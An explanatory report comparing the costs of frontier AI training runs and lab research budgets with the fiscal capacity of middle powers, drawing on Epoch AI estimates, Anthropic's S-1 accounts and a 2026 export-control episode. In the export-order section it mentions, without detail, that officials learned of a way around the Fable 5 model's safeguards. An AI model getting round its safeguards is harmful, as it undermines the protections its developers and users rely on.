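# Frontier AI training budgets and the fiscal capacity of middle powers

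## The bills and the budgets being compared

Developers train a large AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, usually for weeks or months, until the model can write, program and reason. A handful of companies, most of them American, train the most capable models and spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Governments elsewhere depend on what those companies sell. Chatham House, a London think tank, counts dozens of these governments that now have national strategies for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can shape and use in its own interest. Some want to pay for a leading model of their own.

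Whether a middle power could afford a frontier AI training run depends on which cost is compared with which budget. Both "cost" and "budget" can refer to several different sums, some a hundred times larger than others.

### Middle powers and frontier models

The would-be buyers are middle powers. Chatham House defines these, for AI, as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but still hope to influence how the technology develops. That definition is awkward for asking whether these countries can afford to compete, because it assumes they cannot. A more neutral definition is any state with real economic or diplomatic weight other than the United States and China. Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada, India and Saudi Arabia all fit. The European Union counts as a bloc of such states, whose members control far more money than its own modest budget.

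Middle powers would be buying a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability available at a given time. Such a model is expensive to own because it can drop off the frontier within months when somebody else releases a better one.

Some developers accept this and work as fast followers, staying some months behind at lower cost. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) explain that following should be cheaper because a company behind the frontier can learn which ideas work from publications, rumours and the leading models' behaviour, and so skip many experiments. Their evidence is thin, though. Of the two Chinese followers they examined, MiniMax fits the prediction and Z.ai does not. A follower's model may meet a government's needs, but its cost is a poor guide to the cost of a frontier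 model.

### Four bills

The smallest bill is for the **final training run**, the computation that produces a released model. It takes in pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text and other data, and post-training, which turns the result into something people can use. To price a run, Denain and Wu start from the number of arithmetic operations it needs. One operation is a FLOP, and the total measures the size of the run. They then work out how many hours of chip time that takes and multiply by the hourly rent:

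cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so Denain and Wu assume only 15 to 35 percent in pre-training, and less in reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage of post-training. They assume a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Together, these two ranges make the highest cost estimate for a pre-training run of a given size more than four times the lowest.

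To prepare for each final training run, a lab tests ideas at smaller scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. This work and the final runs together make up its research compute. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs accounted for only about 10 to 23 percent of research compute spending. The **annual programme cost** is the total for research compute, staff and data, which is everything a developer must spend in a year to keep producing frontier models.

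Company accounts rarely show that sum separately. Epoch AI sorts the expenses of three developers into research compute, other compute, staff and the rest, though it could not separate out staff costs for Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. "Other compute" includes the cost of answering customers' requests, which falls outside the programme cost. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but that figure covers more than research. A government would also have to pay for answering requests if it wanted its hospitals and ministries to use the model it had trained.

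Another cost is the **purchase of a cluster**, the thousands of linked chips on which a training run takes place. This is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Published costs differ most on this item, because an accountant can charge a run for the machines themselves or only for the time it uses them.

A hypothetical state buys 10,000 chips for $400 million, or $40,000 each including servers and networking. One training run uses all of them for three months, a sixteenth of their four-year useful life. The run's amortised cost, meaning the share of the purchase price charged to it for the time it uses, is therefore $25 million. Renting the same chips at $2 an hour each would have cost about $44 million, because the rental price also has to cover the owner's electricity, building, idle months and profit. Each of these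 three figures can fairly be given as the run's chip cost.

The $25 million figure is right only if the owner has good use for the chips during the other 45 months. A large lab always does, but if a government trains one model and then runs out of money, staff or ideas, its single run cost $400 million minus the resale value of the chips. Amortisation also doesn't help a finance ministry in the first year, when it has to find the full $400 million or a company willing to rent it 10,000 linked chips at once.

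The largest bill, and the one that most often frightens governments, is **hyperscaler capex**, the capital spending of the companies that run the largest data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the expected capital spending of those four and Oracle at more than $700 billion in 2026, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers could come close. That is surely right, but it doesn't show whether such a coalition could train a model, because much of the equipment is used for other purposes, such as renting computers to outside businesses and choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

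Adding AI labs' chip rental bills to cloud companies' capex also counts the same chips twice. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips from cloud companies. Amazon or Microsoft records a chip as capex in the year of purchase, and the lab records the rent on that chip over several years.

### Several kinds of public money

Government figures need the same care, because headlines mostly report pledges and only money that has been paid out can buy chips. A **pledge** is money that somebody has announced, an **appropriation** is money that a legislature has authorised, and a **disbursement** is money that the government has paid out.

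In February 2025 the EU announced that its InvestAI programme would mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres. When the European Commission invited bids for the centres in July 2026, it offered up to €10 billion in EU and national funding and hoped for at least €20 billion more from private investors. Brookings concludes that the public commitment had shrunk. That follows if the original €20 billion was all public money, but this is unclear because officials tend to use "mobilise" for public and private money together, including private money that they merely expect.

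Headlines also leave out the number of years a budget covers. A billion euros over five years is €200 million a year, which is the figure to compare with a lab's annual programme cost. The European Technological Sovereignty Package of June 2026 targeted €422 billion in total investment over a decade, for chips, data centres, cloud services and software as well as AI. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Commission had yet to confirm where the money would come from.

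A single announcement can contain nearly all of these. On 2 December 2026, seven EU states, including France and Germany, and the Commission launched a non-profit research laboratory. It is to start with more than €1 billion, according to the French presidency's press release, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Private partners, including the chip designer AMD, have committed €800 million of seed money over five years, or €160 million a year. The participating states plan to contribute 100 million chip-hours a year on public computers for five years, rather than cash. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, worth $150 million to $300 million a year at the rents Denain and Wu assume. A contribution from the EU still needs approval. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier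 research lab*, and its founders want it to look beyond large language models, which are mainly what today's frontier labs build. Counting the whole billion as public money for a frontier run would therefore be a mistake.

Careful analyses also compare different kinds of sums. Chatham House put the EU's €20 billion at about 5 percent of the $500 billion for Stargate, an American data-centre venture. Companies had promised the $500 billion, a public body had promised the €20 billion, and neither sum was the price of a model.

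Even a fully itemised AI budget shows only what a government has chosen to spend. Its **fiscal capacity** is what it could raise through taxes, borrowing and public funds without endangering its solvency, which for a rich country is far more. A small AI budget may reflect poverty or doubt that the spending is worthwhile. A government also needs an agreed way to raise the money. Brookings argues that Europe could borrow enough to contribute much more but has no mechanism for doing so, because the EU's long-term budget and any new source of revenue require the consent of every member state.

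### The export order of June 2026

Since June 2026, governments outside the United States have had reason to doubt that they will always be able to buy access to the best American models. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US export-control order on 12 June to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models running.

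The government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic considered the workaround minor. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

Allied governments had mixed reactions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The EU had only just negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, called AI capability the central question for national security and defence. Most of the other politicians Nolan quoted were legislators or candidates, including the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky, who wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. Kahn (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*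 that the damage outlasted the order, because customers now knew they needed a fallback.

The significance of the episode is debatable. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, affected Americans as well, and did not affect the older Claude models. It showed that users can lose access to the newest model in an evening. A country with a home-grown model some months behind the frontier would also have had a fallback, and at a lower price. But a home-grown model would not end dependence on the United States. Brookings points out that the cluster planned for Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry, will use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia and so stay within reach of US law.

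### One run or many, alone or together

Some governments want national models, while others would rather pool resources and build frontier models jointly, as Winter-Levy observes in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026). Affordability depends on which approach a government has in mind and how long it plans to sustain it.

For one run, a state needs enough money for the run itself, the use of a large enough cluster for a few months, and enough prior research to know what to train. It could budget for this as a single project, like a bridge. To train a new model each generation, it would have to pay the annual programme cost every year. That cost has been rising, so a fixed five-year pledge would cover a smaller share of it each year. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

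Middle powers can divide the bill in a coalition, and Brookings lists major training runs among the things they might sensibly share. They would also have to agree on who pays, where the chips go and who gets the commercial return, all of which EU states already quarrel over. The question is therefore whether a middle power can pay for one frontier training run or for a new one each generation, and whether it can do so alone or only in a coalition.

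## What one frontier training run costs

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so most available figures are outsiders' estimates. These usually rely on the formula given earlier, which converts a run's FLOP into chip-hours and multiplies them by the hourly rent. An H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated AI training in 2023 and 2024, can perform at most 9.89×10¹⁴ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 35 percent utilisation, it performs about 3.5×10¹⁴ per second, or 1.25×10¹⁸ per hour. A run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 400 million H100-hours and costs about $0.8 billion at $2 an hour.

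The answer moves a long way when utilisation and price move within the ranges that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training:

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | Cost at $1.50 an hour | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 401 million | $0.6 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 25% | 562 million | $0.8 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 15% | 936 million | $1.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.8 billion |

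A government can look for a lower rent, but it can achieve high utilisation only through good engineering. A team that has never kept 100,000 chips working together would probably start near the bottom row, where the run costs $1.4 billion even at the lowest rent.

The formula doesn't include the length of the run, so renting chips for the 35 percent run costs $0.8 billion whether it uses 100,000 chips for about five and a half months or 200,000 for under three. But a state that buys its chips at $40,000 each would pay $4 billion for the smaller cluster and $8 billion for the larger one.

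### Where the inputs come from

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, the training FLOP count is easy to calculate. Pre-training an ordinary model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word). GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3×10²³ FLOP. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) puts the cost at $4 million to $5 million. The same paper puts the cost for the much smaller GPT-2 of 2019 at $43,000, based on 32 of Google's chips running for a week.

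Most leading developers have since stopped publishing such details, so estimators must work from the number of chips and the length of the run, if they can find them, or infer a model's compute from its test scores.

Estimates of what a single run cost can vary widely, as they do for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Epoch AI guessed that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. It based the chip count partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. Multiplying the three low figures gives about $130 million, and multiplying the three high ones gives about $1.2 billion. The true cost probably lies well inside that range, since either extreme would require all three guesses to be wrong in the same direction. But Epoch AI also lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate it labels "low-precision". At 35 percent utilisation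 and $2 per chip-hour, that much compute would cost only about $100 million, less than the low end of the range.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a public database of more than 3,700 models, grades its compute figures by uncertainty. A figure graded "confident", the best grade, can be too high or too low by a factor of three, one graded "likely" by a factor of ten, and one graded "speculative" by a factor of thirty. Cost rises in proportion to compute, so a dollar figure derived from one of these entries is at least as uncertain.

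### The 2024 estimates and the billion-dollar forecast

Most published claims about how fast these costs grow trace back to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which estimated the training costs of 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. Each model ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

Their preferred method charges a run for the value its chips lose while it lasts. Chips lose value mainly because better ones come out, and Cottier and colleagues set the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28 percent. For a run of a few months this gives, approximately:

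amortised cost = value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

The last two terms multiply to about 0.32, and a year has 8,760 hours. If a new chip costs $40,000, including its share of servers and networking, each hour of use costs the run about $1.47 before electricity. A year later the chip is worth about $29,000, and the hourly cost falls to $1.07.

By this method, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million. The hardware for GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million to buy, twenty times as much as the run. When Cottier and colleagues used cloud rental prices instead, their estimates for individual models were about twice as high on average.

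The two methods agree much better on growth. The amortised cost of frontier runs rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), and the rental method gives 2.5-fold. The growth estimate depends more on which models are included than on the method. Google designs its own training chips and doesn't sell them, so their prices are guesswork. Excluding the models trained on those chips raises the estimate to about threefold a year.

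For four models, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the whole development effort, including experiments and staff. Computing hardware accounted for 47 to 64 percent, research staff for 29 to 49 percent and energy for 2 to 6 percent. The staff figure is the least certain because it is based on the list of contributors to each model's paper, an assumption that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their time on the model, and salary data from public websites. It also includes equity, without which staff would account for at most a third of the total. A government couldn't offer equity in a fast-growing company, so it would have to recruit with cash or something else researchers want.

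Countries that hope to compete on cheap electricity would gain only a small cost advantage, because energy is a small share of the total. Halving the power price would have cut the cost of developing these models by 3 percent at most. Cheap and plentiful power may still attract data centres, because developers struggle to find enough of it anywhere.

The study forecast that costs would grow 2.4 times a year, from GPT-4's $40 million to about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The confidence interval for the growth rate gives a range of about $0.6 billion to $2.3 billion. Some in the industry expected much faster growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that models costing more than $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025 (Fortune, 2024).

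### The newest estimates

The most expensive training run with a published estimate is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million. It got that figure both by multiplying chip-hours by an hourly rent of $1.90 to $2.20 and by adding up depreciation and electricity. Both calculations use the same 246 million H100-hours, so their agreement doesn't confirm that number. Epoch AI inferred the hours from what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up. It warns that xAI's public statements on the subject are often vague. If the hours are off by a factor of three, the margin of error for Epoch AI's best-graded compute figures, the true cost could be anywhere from about $160 million to $1.5 billion.

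The estimated size of the run is also hard to reconcile with its chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, the same as the worked example, which came to $0.8 billion. Doing that much computation in 246 million chip-hours would require 57 percent utilisation, well above what Denain and Wu consider realistic. xAI may have done part of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is twice as fast, or one of the two estimates may be wrong. Either way, two defensible methods of pricing a single run differ by more than $300 million.

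Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database. By July 2026, the highest cost had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, adjusted for inflation. If costs had kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the increase would have been about eighteenfold.

Yet the growth rate now in general use is higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. The same page reports that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives about 3.4, close to the estimated growth in costs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses 3.5, and projects that the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, use a range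 of 2 to 3.5 when they argue that most states cannot keep pace with the leaders.

If training costs had grown 3.5-fold each year after GPT-4, a frontier run would have cost about 65 times as much by July 2026, or $2.6 billion. The public record shows no such increase. Secrecy must be part of the explanation, since a database can't include the cost of a run whose size outsiders can't estimate. Developers certainly have the machines for bigger runs. The largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, and could supply the worked example's 400 million chip-hours in eleven days.

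The billion-dollar forecast was probably right, and it may already have come true. Starting from Grok 4's $490 million, costs would have passed $1 billion in early 2026 at the faster growth rate and by about May at the slower one. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) assumes a cost of about $1.5 billion for a frontier run in 2026 as the starting point of a scenario, but no published estimate of an actual run confirms that figure. Amodei's faster timetable has even less support, because the public estimates include no billion-dollar run from 2024 and nothing close to $10 billion from 2025.

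Forecasts for later years depend heavily on how fast hardware costs fall. In the *Memory Scarcity* scenario, the compute in a frontier run grows 2.5-fold a year and the cost of each operation falls by 25 percent a year, so a run costs $18 billion in 2030. If memory chips stay scarce and the cost per operation falls by only 10 percent a year, the run costs $38 billion. Both rates of decline are slower than the recent one. Epoch AI's 49 percent annual improvement means that the cost of an operation has been falling by about a third each year, and at that pace the 2030 run would cost about $12 billion.

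All these figures assume compute grows at half its recent rate. If costs instead rose 3.5-fold a year from $1.5 billion, a run in 2030 would cost more than $200 billion. It's hard to see who would pay that for one model, so growth in cost will almost certainly slow before then. A government planning for 2030 can't tell from this evidence whether a run will cost $10 billion or $40 billion.

### Why costs rise unevenly

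OpenAI probably used less computation to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, even though GPT-5 was better for many purposes. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of post-training.

Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they found ways to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could let a developer match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer spending $2 million on post-training would need $20 million of pre-training, down from $200 million, to reach the same performance. The estimate is rough because it comes from limited data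 and varies with the test used to measure performance.

The saving couldn't last, because expanding post-training adds little to the bill only while post-training is a small part of it. Tripling post-training adds 2 percent to the cost of a $202 million run if it accounts for $2 million, but doubles the cost if it accounts for half. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1 percent of the run would catch up with pre-training in eight months. Epoch AI therefore judged in September 2025 that such growth could last little more than a year, and that GPT-6, which OpenAI has since released, would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

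A shortage of chips also limited run sizes. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's, would have used around half of them for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You called committing that many chips to one run "pretty irresponsible", and didn't expect a pre-training run of that size until 2027. The run would cost $1.6 billion on H100s at the worked example's settings, or $0.8 billion on chips with twice the performance per dollar.

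Developers have also made runs larger by making them longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and thinks runs could stop getting longer around 2027. After that, a larger run would need a larger cluster. This might barely change rental bills, but a state that wanted to own its machines would need more money upfront.

Because of the shift to post-training, the most expensive run is a poor guide to the price of a leading model. Willison (2025) quotes a note by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, saying Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. That is less than a tenth of the estimate for Grok 4, which observers did not find markedly better than rivals trained on less. Anthropic also said that future models would be much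 bigger. Still, a middle power may not have to match the world's largest run if its researchers know how to get as much out of a smaller one. They learn this through experiments, which the price of the final run does not include.

### Costs that the estimates leave out

Epoch AI's cost estimate for GPT-4.5 excludes the trial runs that OpenAI used to prepare for the final training run. The cost of less than $6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V3 model in 2024 also covers only the final run.

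Cottier and colleagues allowed for experiments and failed attempts in their estimates of whole-development costs. They assumed total compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, based on evidence from GPT-3, two openly documented models and Meta's computing infrastructure. This raised the hardware cost for GPT-4 from $40 million to $90 million. The allowance now looks too small, because final runs took only about 10 to 23 percent of research compute at the companies Denain and Wu studied.

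Even the fuller estimates omit some costs. Cottier and colleagues left out data-centre buildings, interest on money borrowed to buy chips, the staff who keep the machines running, and the cost of acquiring training data. Data costs have probably become more important since then, because reinforcement learning needs many well-designed tasks with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI notes that these tasks take time to design and collect.

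The start of a training run is also becoming harder to define. A developer can use a large model to write practice material for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the compute that went into the larger one. Including it would make some seemingly cheap models expensive. If it is left out, a state that budgets for a cheap run must already own a large model or have permission to use someone else's. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers from using their models' output to build competing models.

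Failed runs are the hardest of these costs to estimate because companies rarely announce them. An established lab can spread the loss across many projects. But if a government budgeted $1 billion for one run and a fault in the data or code ruined it halfway through, the government would have to ask its legislature for more money.

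## What a frontier lab spends in a year

In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of this went on the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. Denain and Wu use this estimate as their starting point.

### Final runs as a share of research

In January 2026, two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong and disclosed what they spent on research compute. Both also publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of their final training runs and compare it with that spending. This helped them check whether the earlier figures, which came from one company in one year, were unusual.

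Denain and Wu took a year of research spending from each company's listing documents and matched it with the models the company released over a year starting one quarter later. They used this lag because a lab pays for research months before the model comes out. Then they converted each model's FLOP into dollars with the formula given earlier. Outsiders don't know the utilisation or the chip price, so they ran the calculation 50,000 times, drawing both at random from assumed ranges.

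| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

These shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu could only place its training cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That figure is too low, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves the research behind them in the total. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its research figure includes computing services bought from other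 companies but not the machines Z.ai owns.

Denain and Wu also give inconsistent figures for utilisation in reinforcement learning, with 5 to 20 percent in the main text but 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. At the lower range, a run with a lot of reinforcement learning costs more, and final runs make up a larger share of the total.

Denain and Wu stress that they have only three data points, each with wide error bars, but the basic finding still looks sound. Final runs would have had to cost $2.5 billion, five times the estimate, to account for half of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

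These shares may have changed by late 2026. Reinforcement learning has made final runs bigger, which raises their share. Researchers also now hand much of their work to AI agents, and the computing those agents use lowers it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Nobody outside the labs knows which effect is larger.

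### From one run to a research budget

The shares convert the price of a run into the price of the research around it:

research compute = cost of final runs ÷ final runs' share of research compute

If final training runs take a tenth of research compute spending, a lab that spends $1 billion on them spends about $10 billion on research compute in total. OpenAI's share gives $10.4 billion, Z.ai's $8.1 billion and MiniMax's $4.4 billion. The confidence interval for MiniMax without Hailuo runs from $4.3 billion to $15.6 billion, which gives a fair idea of how uncertain the multiplier is.

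The $1 billion has to cover every final training run in the year. By this estimate, a lab that trains a $1 billion flagship and several smaller models would need more than $10 billion, while a state that wants only one model would not.

A more serious objection is that the multiplier is based on what labs chose to spend, and nobody has shown that they needed to spend that much. OpenAI used investors' money to explore many products, and a government that wanted one good language model could skip much of that work. But a team that also skipped the experiments would be spending $1 billion on a training recipe it had never tried at a smaller scale, and if the recipe failed, it would not know why. The minimum must be between one and ten times the cost of the training run, and the accounts of three companies aren't enough to narrow that range.

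MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, but most of the difference disappears without Hailuo, MiniMax's video model. The comparison therefore gives less support than it first seemed to for the idea that a follower should need less.

MiniMax may also have saved money by training its models on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges for this purpose, which an allied government would find hard to do secretly on that scale. The evidence against Z.ai is much weaker. Testers at Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, found that its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, but this could come from AI-written text on the web.

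The stronger argument for following is the difference in total spending. OpenAI spent 23 times as much on research compute as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax. Many rich countries could afford Z.ai's $216 million a year without much trouble. Z.ai has also done well. In October 2026 Epoch AI ranked its GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model (one that anybody can download) at cybersecurity tasks, equal to the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

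But the $216 million doesn't show what it costs to be seven months behind, because Z.ai spent it in the year to June 2025, well over a year before Epoch AI's ranking. Its costs have probably risen a good deal since.

### Anthropic's accounts

The fullest accounts of a frontier developer are in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a document that US regulators require from a company that wants to sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and added unaudited third-quarter results a week later.

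The table below combines several reports of those figures. The 2023 compute cost comes from *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), and the 2025 cost from *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). The 2024 cost is derived from Almazora's report that the 2025 cost was roughly triple that of 2024. The figure for the second quarter of 2026 comes from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The first-quarter figure is the half-year total of $8.945 billion in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) minus the second-quarter figure. The third-quarter figure comes from *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

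| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | $0.04 billion | $10.56 |
| 2024 | about $2.4 billion | $0.39 billion | about $6.30 |
| 2025 | $7.3 billion | $4.6 billion | $1.59 |
| January to March 2026 | $3.3 billion | $4.7 billion | $0.71 |
| April to June 2026 | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | $0.48 |
| July to September 2026 | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion | $0.58 |

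Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. At the third-quarter rate, it would spend nearly $40 billion in a year. The growth rate of four times a year given by You fits the table, in which spending rose seventeenfold from 2023 to 2025, or just over four times a year.

This bill includes the cost of serving customers, so it is larger than the cost of research compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. The $9.7 billion can't all be computing costs, because Anthropic's entire compute bill for the period was $8.945 billion. It is most likely the whole research and development expense, including researchers' pay.

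If the $2.4 billion is nearly all computing, about $6.5 billion of the bill is left for research and other uses, such as free accounts. That remainder is 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending and amounts to $13 billion at an annual rate. If final training runs took 10 to 23 percent of the $13 billion, they cost $1.3 billion to $3 billion a year across all of Anthropic's models. This is at least compatible with the forecast that a single frontier run would cost about $1 billion by now.

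Third-quarter compute spending is harder to divide between research and serving customers. Anthropic has been buying computing to keep up with demand, so customers may have used a larger share. Research compute was running at about $29 billion a year if serving customers still took 27 percent of the total, or about $20 billion if it took half.

Staff cost much less than computing. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on staff in the third quarter, including $1.1 billion in stock, up from $489 million a year earlier. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports total operating expenses of $17.5 billion, so staff accounted for about a tenth. In the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of development costs. These shares are only loosely comparable, because the first covers a whole company and the second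 covers single models, but computing costs have clearly grown faster than payroll.

At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's staff cost $6.8 billion a year. Adding research compute brings the annual programme cost to roughly $27 billion to $36 billion. This estimate is too high in that it counts employees who sell the product and do no research, but it also includes nothing for data, which none of the published breakdowns lists separately.

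### The price of short notice

Anthropic's compute bill rose by 77 percent between the second and third quarters while its revenue rose by 47 percent, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the change to a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity and to $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than computing on its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Dina adds that the news site TechCrunch linked the weaker margin to deals with smaller cloud companies, such as Britain's Nscale.

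A government that wanted a large cluster for a few months would be renting in the same market, with less experience and no long relationship with any supplier. It would probably pay a rent near the top of the range Denain and Wu assume, or higher. To get a lower rent, it would have to sign a multi-year contract and keep paying even when its researchers had nothing to train.

### Contracts worth $895 billion

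Anthropic has signed for years on an enormous scale. A draft of the prospectus that leaked in September listed at least $518 billion of commitments. Almazora gives the terms:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | five-year leases | only if one side defaults |
| Google | at least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | none: Anthropic pays for any shortfall in use |
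| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | similar to Google's |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceX (through xAI) | up to $84.5 billion | to 2029 | 90 days' notice for most of it |

An agreement with the chip designer AMD, worth more than $20 billion, makes up the rest. Anthropic must pay about 80 percent of the $518 billion even if it uses little computing. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts together make up exactly that share.

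Later counts of Anthropic's commitments were mostly higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put those in the October filing at roughly $800 billion. Other readers of the filing reached lower totals, starting at $542 billion, apparently because they left out some of the leases. Anthropic's November amendment gave a total of $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. By then the maximum for SpaceX had reached $120.5 billion and the commitment to Google $121.3 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that the $895.4 billion excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments.

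Some of the contracts run for two decades, so the more useful figure is the amount due before the end of 2030, which *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) puts at about $448 billion. Spread evenly from October 2026, that is about $105 billion a year, more than two and a half times what Anthropic spends on compute now.

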